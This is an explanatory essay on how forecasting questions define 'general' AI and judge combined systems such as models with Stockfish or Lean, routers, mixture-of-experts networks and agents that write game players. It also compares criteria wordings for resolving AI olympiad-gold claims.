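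Suppose the program is the chess engine Stockfish. The model writes down the position, Stockfish returns a move, and the model passes it on. A model that plays like a casual amateur on its own would then beat Magnus Carlsen. Stockfish's developers supplied all the extra skill, while the model only had to recognise a chess position and copy it correctly. If one rule of chess changed, Stockfish might not help, and the model would go back to playing like an amateur.

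Lean is different because it checks proofs, and the model still has to find them. Checking helps the model a great deal by letting it discard failed attempts. Shao and colleagues point out that better reasoning in ordinary language has also made recent formal provers much more effective. They cite Seed-Prover, which did well at the 2025 olympiad although ByteDance had not specially optimized the system's ordinary-language reasoning for theorem proving.

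Testing the model alone, the tool alone and the two together can show where the skill lies. In the AlphaGeometry experiments, GPT-4 added only one problem to what the symbolic engine solved alone, so almost all the skill was in the engine. The same comparison with Lean would favour the model, because Lean has no proof to check until the model writes one.

Under Metaculus's definition, a model combined with Stockfish would fairly clearly fail if chess were one of the listed tasks, because the engine would be a sub-system specialized to that task. Lean and a Python interpreter are harder to judge, since Lean serves most of mathematics and the interpreter serves thousands of unrelated tasks. The definition doesn't specify how narrow a tool has to be to count as a specialized sub-system.

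### Routers and mixtures of experts

GPT-5's router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model before either began its answer. Either model could have answered the question alone. OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as when users switched models and how often the answers were correct.

A mixture-of-experts network also sends its input to different parts, but it does so inside a single model. Some of its layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a gate that picks a few of them for each word or piece of a word. If *x* is the list of numbers that represents the word at that point, the output is

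y = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x)

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert *i*, and gᵢ(x) is the weight the gate gives that output, which is zero for experts it did not select. In DeepSeek's V3 models, on which DeepSeekMath-V2 is based, the gate selects 8 of 256 experts in each such layer. The selection can change with every word, so even a short answer can use many different combinations.

The name "expert" is misleading, because an expert in a mixture-of-experts model is a sub-network that cannot answer a question by itself. Developers train the gate and the experts together, on the same data and toward the same goal, rather than training one expert on law and another on chemistry and then joining them. The division of labour emerges during this joint training.

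Systems made of several parts differ in what they lose when one part is removed. Without its fast model, GPT-5 could still answer every question, but more slowly. If a company connected a chess program and an algebra program with a router, removing the chess program would leave the product unable to play chess. Removing an expert from a mixture-of-experts network would damage the network somewhat.

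The mixture-of-experts network is therefore unified by any sensible reading, unlike the chess-and-algebra product. GPT-5 consisted of separate models, but they differed mainly in speed and depth of reasoning, so "specialized to tasks" does not describe them well. GPT-5 therefore probably meets Metaculus's definition, although a panel could reasonably disagree.

Some products are specialized even though all their main parts are general. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the best forecasting systems come from start-ups and hobbyists who add tricks to ordinary language models. In one, models from different companies investigate separate parts of a question and debate the answer.

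*The AI Forecasting Agenda* calls these products specialized AIs and estimates that plain ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind them. If that is right, most of the forecasting skill comes from the general models, and the start-ups add about half a year of progress. The language models inside such a product could also draft a contract, but the forecasting procedure around them would be useless for that task. Metaculus's ban on specialized sub-systems doesn't exclude such a product, because its sub-systems are general, so only the phrase "applicable to many problems" rules it out.

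People can also treat separate systems as one when they credit one model with another's achievements. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. Within days OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that a more capable internal model had generated the proof, while Astra put it into formal language and verified it. The paper warns that abilities spread over several systems are not necessarily abilities of Astra. If OpenAI put both models behind one router, however, it would be more reasonable to credit the resulting product with both models' abilities.

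### An agent that writes its own game player

A general model that has to finish an Atari game can write a program to play it instead of playing it directly. In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Jiayi Weng (2026), who maintains software for running game environments, describes trying this with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, using the model GPT-5.4. Codex was not allowed to train a neural network, so it had to write an ordinary program that chose which buttons to press.

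Weng first asked Codex to write a strategy for the game *Breakout*, and the resulting program was mediocre. He then asked it to keep testing and improving its work. Codex tried the controls, wrote code to locate the ball and paddle, played full games, watched the recordings and edited the program.

An early version scored 387 by predicting where the ball would land. It returned the ball reliably, but the ball settled into a loop and stopped hitting new bricks. Codex found this in the recordings and added a rule that shifted the paddle's aim after a long time without points, which raised the score to 507. Better handling of fast, low balls raised it to 839, and adjustments for the end of the game raised it to 864, the maximum. These versions read the ball's position from the game's memory, but a later one reached the same score using only the screen.

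Weng then ran Codex on 57 Atari games without human help. Each run could use up to 20 million frames of play, which is about 93 hours at 60 frames a second, just under the 100 hours that Metaculus allows for *Montezuma's Revenge*.

The results for that game were poor. In an earlier attempt, Codex wrote a program that searched the game's possible situations. It got closer to the first key but never scored. In the large experiment, the best run that used only the screen scored 400 points, about what a player gets for the first key and one door, and was far from exploring all 24 rooms. Its program was essentially a fixed list of 86 short moves lasting about 30 seconds. Like Go-Explore's raw routes, it would probably fail if the timing changed slightly.

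A better agent might write a search like Go-Explore's, which returns to promising places and explores from there. Without saved games to reload, the program would have to replay the route from the start each time. If an average attempt took three minutes, 100 hours would allow only 2,000 attempts, and random exploration would waste most of them. The agent would have to look at the screens and work out, for example, that a key probably opens a door, and its general knowledge could determine whether it succeeds.

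During play, all the skill is in the program, so switching off the language model would not affect the score. The program would be useless for any other game, but the agent that wrote it can write new ones, and Weng's other games are evidence of this. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human reference score, Codex's median across the 57 games was 0.83, taking the better of two input types for each game. Two versions of a standard reinforcement learning method scored 0.80 and 0.98. These figures leave out the cost of running Codex itself.

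Agents can also build specialized neural networks. Clauday's *Frontier Coding Agents Now Implement AlphaZero in Three Hours* describes a test in which four agents each had three hours on consumer hardware to build and train an AlphaZero-style player for Connect Four. Claude Opus 4.7's players went first against a perfect opponent and won in seven of eight trials. No other agent's players won in more than two. These players are as narrow as AlphaZero's chess network, but a general model built them, whereas DeepMind's researchers built AlphaZero. This is a small example of Drexler's idea that machines could develop new AI services.

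Whether the model or a person writes the specialized part matters a great deal. ARC-AGI-3, the later version of Chollet's test, consists of unfamiliar games without instructions. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using a harness written by people, scored 97.1% on a game those people knew and 0% on one they did not. The high score mostly reflected their work.

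ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games for itself and invented a shorthand to keep track of them. Its score still depended on the harness. It scored 62.7% when it could carry only its own notes forward, and 99.9% when the harness also preserved its reasoning between requests. But both harnesses helped with memory rather than with strategy for a particular game.

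Metaculus's definition does not settle how to treat an agent that writes its own game-playing program. If the agent writes the program during the test, the program is the agent's own work, so it seems unfair to call the result "cobbled together". But if the developer keeps the program and ships it with a chatbot that takes the test the next day, the same code is a sub-system specialized to *Montezuma's Revenge*, no different in principle from Stockfish. The ruling would depend on when the agent wrote the code, which the definition does not mention.

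### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was about to leave Meta, argued on a podcast that no intelligence is general. If he is right, there is no line between general and specialized intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his argument that people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialized and its apparent generality is "simply an illusion". He gave the example of chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they lack the memory and speed to explore many lines of play. He also said that robots still can't do what any cat can.

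Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialize to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. This follows from a mathematical result called the no-free-lunch theorem. For example, suppose a program sees two digits, each 0 or 1, and has to predict a third. If all eight possible sequences are equally likely, every prediction rule is right in exactly four of them. A rule can do better only by favouring sequences that are more common than others.

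Hassabis argued that a system can be general without being good at every possible problem. In theory, he wrote, the architecture of a general system can learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. He considers human brains and today's large AI models approximate examples. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

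LeCun is right that "general" means little until someone says which range of tasks it covers, but some systems are still more specialized than others. A person who plays chess badly can also cook and could learn shogi within a week, while Deep Blue could do neither. LeCun seems to accept such a scale. The Decoder reported that he thinks real intelligence shows in solving new problems without prior training, and that he later proposed replacing AGI with the concept of "superhuman adaptable intelligence". Adaptability comes in degrees, and Chollet's measure of intelligence is one attempt to quantify it.

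Hassabis's reply counts against LeCun's strongest claim but does little to help classify actual systems. What an architecture could learn with unlimited time and data is almost no guide to what a particular set of weights can do today. AlphaGeometry's language model and the models behind chatbots are all transformers, yet AlphaGeometry's handles only geometry. Hassabis also distinguishes what an architecture could learn from what current systems can do. Fortune (2026) reported that he told a Davos audience in January that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI.

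### Which combinations have a clear answer

General and specialized systems differ by degree, in how many unrelated tasks they can do now and how much human help they need to take up a new one. Some combinations still have a clear answer under Metaculus's definition, and for others we can identify the fact that would decide the matter.

| Combination | Would "unified" admit it? | What could change the ruling |
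|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Unknown | Tests of the published weights outside mathematics |
| General model trained on a specialized system's output | Yes | Nothing about the source of the data |
| General model with Stockfish, on a chess task | No | Playing without the engine |
| General model with Lean, on a proof task | Probably | A strict view of what counts as a specialized sub-system |
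| GPT-5's router | Probably | A rule that requires one set of weights |
| Mixture-of-experts network | Yes | Nothing about its internal routing |
| Agent that writes a game player during the test | Probably | Evidence that the developer saved the program or supplied the strategy |

The uncertainty about DeepSeekMath-V2 is factual, and an afternoon of testing could remove much of it. The agent that writes its own game player is the hardest case, because two people could agree on everything it did and still disagree about the ruling. It may also be the first case a Metaculus panel faces, because programming agents keep improving for commercial reasons, and one of them could write a program that explores all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*.

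## How can a criterion be worded to settle whether a system is general enough?

A panel that applies Metaculus's word "unified" has to decide how narrow a tool may be and when an agent must have written its code. Other question writers have tried to avoid these decisions by replacing the word with a fact that a judge can look up, such as whether the public can use the model or whether its parts share weights. These facts are not the same as generality, so each wording either admits some specialized systems or excludes some general ones.

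### Public availability

Metaculus question 26754, *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024), opened on 2 August 2024, shortly after AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 reached silver. It covers only large language models (LLMs) that are publicly available. The availability condition excludes AlphaProof, which Google did not release, and the models with which OpenAI and Google reached gold in July 2025.

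In December 2024, 15 forecasters on Metaculus gave a median date of November 2025. Metaculus showed 10 January 2026 by early July 2025, and 24 July 2026 by November 2025. The estimate moved to a date more than six months later even though two language models had won gold in between. Neither model was public, and once the 2025 olympiad had passed without a public winner, forecasters had reason to look to the next one. The November estimate matched the day Anthropic published Claude Opus 5's full marks. It is unclear whether Metaculus has since resolved the question, or to which date.

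Question writers disagree about what "public" means. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) required only that some people outside the laboratory could run the model, so a safety tester with early access would count. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal in the International* (2021) is stricter. In autumn 2025, its estimate was 15 August 2026, only three weeks later than the estimate for question 26754.

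Requiring public access lets outsiders try a model on other tasks, but it can also reduce participation. Scientific American reported that mathematicians testing AI on research problems in 2026 insisted on publicly available models. In a pilot round that February, companies' internal efforts had far outperformed their public models. Only OpenAI and three academic groups agreed to the next round's more rigorous rules.

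A company could meet the access condition by publishing a theorem prover, which is presumably why the title of question 26754 also specifies an LLM. That requirement raises the problem of what counts as an LLM.

### Shared parameters

Jacob Pfau, who created Manifold's *Will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on IMO before 2026?*, wrote a test for systems that join a language model to a prover. Such a system counts as a language model if the prover uses weights "which are also back-propagated through during natural language pre-training". Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and back-propagation calculates how to adjust each weight. The prover therefore has to share weights with a network that learned ordinary language.

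AlphaGeometry fails this test because its symbolic engine has no trained weights. AlphaProof is harder to judge because its network learned to predict computer code and mathematical writing before it specialized in Lean. If mathematical prose counts as natural language, AlphaProof passes as a language model even though it cannot hold a conversation. The test concerns where the weights came from, and later training may have removed most of the network's earlier abilities.

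Pfau also allowed "arbitrary scaffolding, search, program use", which judges could interpret differently. If a chatbot calls AlphaGeometry's engine, one judge could see permitted program use and another could see a prover that doesn't share the chatbot's weights. The structure of a closed model may also be uncertain, so Pfau reserved the right to wait up to a year if reports about it conflicted.

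He kept other requirements loose on purpose. A trader wanted separate limits of four and a half hours for each day of the exam, as students have, but he kept a joint limit of nine hours to avoid a situation where nobody had run the precise test. The limit's stated purpose was to exclude publicity stunts that used absurd amounts of computing. Running thousands of calls in parallel does not get around it, because the rules count their "effective serial run-time". One commenter on the market estimated that nine hours at GPT-4's speed allowed about a million tokens, or roughly 100 attempts at each problem.

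On 14 July 2025, shortly before that year's exam, Manifold traders put the chance of a yes at 16%. By 16 December it was 91%. Some of the rise may have followed the July gold medals, but DeepSeek's result in late November came from a model that the public could download. When a trader called Bayesian asked whether the result was sufficient, Pfau replied that it "very likely" counted, though he wanted to check the paper and would probably disqualify the model if DeepSeek had generated practice questions from the 2025 exam. An automatic summary on the page, dated 2 December, names DeepSeek R1, an older model, but the date fits DeepSeekMath-V2. Pfau's final ruling is unconfirmed, although his comment and the price both suggested a yes.

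Willison (2025) described DeepSeekMath-V2 as a "specialist mathematical reasoning LLM", and a model can be both a specialist and an LLM. It writes proofs in ordinary language, and its weights come from a general model, so it easily passes Pfau's test. It would have been wrong to read the 91% as a forecast about general-purpose models.

### The same weights on several unrelated tasks

A question writer who wants breadth can name the other tasks a system must perform. For example, a criterion could require one set of weights, without further training, to win olympiad gold and also to reach stated scores in programming, law and reading charts. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 would fail, as would a router in front of several specialized models. A network trained on exactly the listed tasks could still pass, a loophole that fergusq found in Metaculus's question 3479. A longer list makes such a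 network more expensive to build but doesn't rule it out.

With published weights, a tester can run every task on the same downloaded file. With a closed model, the tester sends requests and cannot see which weights produce the answers. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5 says that safety filters refused 5% of the requests to Opus 5 on FrontierBench, a set of 74 hard tasks that includes much science and engineering, and an older model, Opus 4.8, answered instead. For Claude Fable 5, the filters flagged 42% of requests. Anthropic disclosed this, but a user might not notice such a switch. The criterion should therefore state how to score answers from a substitute model, most simply as failures.

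### A ban on task-specific training

A commenter on *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* worried that any winning model would have already seen the olympiad's problems or very similar ones. They gave a 30–35% chance that an AI "NOT trained on prior IMO/maths contest questions" would win by 2026. Metaculus's old limit on SAT exams was a milder rule of the same type.

A ban of this kind addresses Chollet's complaint that developers can produce skill by supplying training data. But the rule is strange for an exam that students prepare for by working through past papers, often for years, and no human gold medallist could meet it. It would also disqualify a model that had read a few old problems among billions of web pages, unless the criterion's author set a threshold, and any threshold would be arbitrary.

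Checking what a system was trained on is the larger difficulty. Even the developer's own account can be wrong, and outsiders have much less information. In November 2025, Anthropic corrected its report on Claude Opus 4.5, in which it had stated that the only ARC-AGI-1 puzzles it used in training were from the public training set. It had actually mixed the public training and test puzzles together and trained on part of the mixture. The report's original chart included scores on the public test puzzles, so Anthropic replaced them with scores on a semi-private set that it had not used in training.

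The ban also penalizes disclosure. Gemini fails because Google listed its olympiad preparations in 2025. OpenAI published less, and its model would pass if the judge accepted developers' statements.

### A surprise task after the model is fixed

Developers cannot train a model for a task that nobody has named yet. Some forecasting questions about the olympiad use part of this idea by fixing the model before the problems are known. Manifold's *How many points above the gold cutoff will the best 2026 IMO* requires developers to finalize the AI before the competition starts. Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal* required a model that was already public or described in detail in a public paper. Traders gave this outcome a 5% chance.

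"Finalized" needs a definition too. *AI achieves silver medal standard* reports that during the 2024 contest, AlphaProof kept training on variants of the problems it was trying to solve. This changed its weights but not its procedure, and Paul Christiano's clarified terms for his bet would have accepted a fixed procedure.

A model's instructions can also contain information about the exam. Lovre, who ran the market on models accessible before the 2025 olympiad, resolved it "no" on 29 July 2025. A trader objected that researchers had since got gold-level work from Gemini 2.5 Pro with a better harness. Lovre replied that the researchers had given the model hints, and that people who know the solutions can unintentionally nudge a model toward them. Lovre offered to refund every losing trader double if the same prompt got one of the same models to gold or near gold on the 2026 problems. Requiring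 the same prompt and model on new problems is also a good rule for a criterion, because it fixes the instructions as well as the weights.

All this produces surprise problems, while the task itself is still olympiad mathematics. For a surprise task, an independent tester could publish a long list of unrelated tasks, wait until the developer had fixed the model, and then draw five at random. If a model can do a share *q* of the list, the probability that it does at least four of the five is about

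q⁵ + 5q⁴(1 − q)

A model that can do 95% of the list passes 98% of the time, while one that can do 20% passes about once in 150 tries. A developer could still train on the entire list, but if the list is long and varied enough, that training would produce a fairly general model.

Of the tests in use, ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to settling whether a system is general enough, because its games are unfamiliar and an outside body runs it. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) confirms that the model scored about 30%. That score can't settle the question without a pass mark, and although the games are unfamiliar, they all belong to one family of tasks. ARC Prize also had time to try only one effort setting, a practical limit on any test that can't begin until the model is finished.

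### A judge's decision

An author can also leave the decision to people, as Metaculus's general-AI questions do when there is a dispute. The Manifold market on the Christiano–Yudkowsky bet was to resolve yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. This was a weak safeguard in theory, because one of the two stood to gain from a yes. One trader complained that the outcome would depend on whether "two random people" thought the test was fair, and that nobody could be more than 80% confident of that. Another asked why a version with cash prizes had closed and was told that the criteria were "not really good enough". In the end, the two men did not disagree, and the market resolved without trouble.

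Naming an organisation as judge can work less well. Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* relies on the IMO Grand Challenge, which never had official rules, and the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad, a prize competition. It resolves yes if either shows that an AI has won. The price was about 82% in June 2026 but reportedly 15% in August, after companies had reported perfect scores. The market was small, so its price means little, but the fall makes sense if traders doubted that either body would declare a winner.

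The olympiad's organisers are another possible judge. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Chatbots Claim Gold at International Math Olympiad* reported that OpenAI had not entered the 2025 contest, so the organisers could not verify its score. If a criterion had required their confirmation, Google's 35 points would have counted but OpenAI's identical score would not.

A panel is useful for cases the criterion's author didn't foresee, such as an agent that writes its own game player. But forecasters then have to predict the panel's decision as well as the machine's performance.

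### Grading breadth instead of ruling on it

A criterion can also define "general enough" as a level on a scale. In 2023 Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a grid called "Levels of AGI". Its rows measure performance, or how a system compares with people at a given task, and its columns measure generality, which *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes as "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold".

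*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes a grid that grades narrow and general systems separately. A "competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "expert" at the 90th and a "virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The Go program AlphaGo is "Virtuoso Narrow AI", whereas the general systems of about 2024 reached only the lowest grade, "Emerging AGI". The grid prevents the usual confusion between narrow and general performance, because an Olympiad gold medal can raise a system's narrow grade without changing its general one.

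According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the grid classes every system as either narrow or general, however many tasks it can do. They propose five degrees of generality, based on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) had already added a "broad" column, where Gato might belong, for diverse tasks in several domains. The objection is fair because most of the disputed systems fall between the two original columns.

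The percentiles also make a question hard to resolve. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the grid, acknowledges that existing efforts lack robust comparisons with human performance. Without results for skilled adults on a wide range of tasks, an outsider cannot tell whether a model is at the 50th percentile or the 90th.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores systems on ten abilities worth 10 points each, and 100 points means AGI. The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from over a century of statistical work on ability tests.

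| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Under Hendrycks and colleagues' scoring, a system that did only mathematics could get at most 10 points. GPT-5 already had all 10, and an olympiad gold would have added nothing, because the mathematics on their list goes no further than calculus. They tested GPT-5 in its automatic mode, with the router switched on, so their score measures what a product can do and does not require one set of weights.

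*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to adding up the points, because a high score in one ability can hide the complete absence of another. GPT-5 scored 57 although it could not store new long-term memories at all. How much this matters depends on the threshold. A system could reach 90 points with full marks in nine abilities and none in the tenth. To score above 95, it would need more than 5 points in the tenth ability even if the other nine were perfect. A separate minimum for each ability, like the one Metaculus removed from its stronger question, would make this requirement explicit.

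*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits the ten abilities with a structure that psychologists fixed beforehand, so a developer cannot pick a favourable subset after seeing the results. It also notes that the definition covers many domains but does not require a system to transfer its skills to novel conditions, whereas a surprise task would.

According to Hendrycks and colleagues, anyone can assess the tasks by hand, but Manifold's *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* accepts a score only from them or from a third party with a credibly comparable method. It lists GPT-5 at 58 points, one more than the paper's current figure. A one-point difference doesn't matter at that level, but it could decide a question when a model is close to 95.

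### Six olympiad results under five wordings

The table applies five of these wordings to six results from the mathematics olympiad. It covers only the condition about generality and ignores the medal, since the 2024 pair won only silver. Each ruling applies to the exact version that earned the score. The table leaves out a judge's decision because that would depend on the judge. "Unknown" means that public information cannot settle the cell, and "untested" means that anyone could settle it by running the published weights.

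| Result | Public can use it | Pfau's shared parameters | Same weights on unrelated tasks | No olympiad-specific training | Surprise task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | No | No | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's experimental model, 2025 | No | Yes, by OpenAI's account | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Gemini Deep Think, advanced version, 2025 | No | Yes, by Google's account | Unknown | No | Unknown |
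| DeepSeekMath-V2, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Untested | No | Untested |
| dots-note-3.0, 2026 | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 5, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Depends on the pass mark |

Some of these rulings are debatable. AlphaProof alone might pass Pfau's test, but AlphaGeometry 2's engine cannot, and both systems were needed to score the 28 points. OpenAI has said that it also entered its model, unchanged, in a programming contest, which adds one subject close to mathematics. The dots-note-3.0 entry used tools to check and improve its proofs, and if one of them was a separately trained prover, Pfau's test would exclude the system.

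The conditions in the first two columns don't distinguish DeepSeekMath-V2, which was trained as a specialist, from Claude Opus 5, which also handles law, medicine and programming. No result definitely satisfies the ban on olympiad training, so a question with that condition could stay open for years while models became much better at the exam.

Nine of the ten unknown cells are for versions that the public cannot use. If the three developers released those exact versions, outsiders could settle six of the nine by testing. They could probably settle a seventh, about dots-note-3.0's tools, by inspecting the harness if it were released with the weights. The other two, which are about training, would stay unknown. So would the tenth cell, which is for Claude Opus 5, a model that has been public since July 2026.
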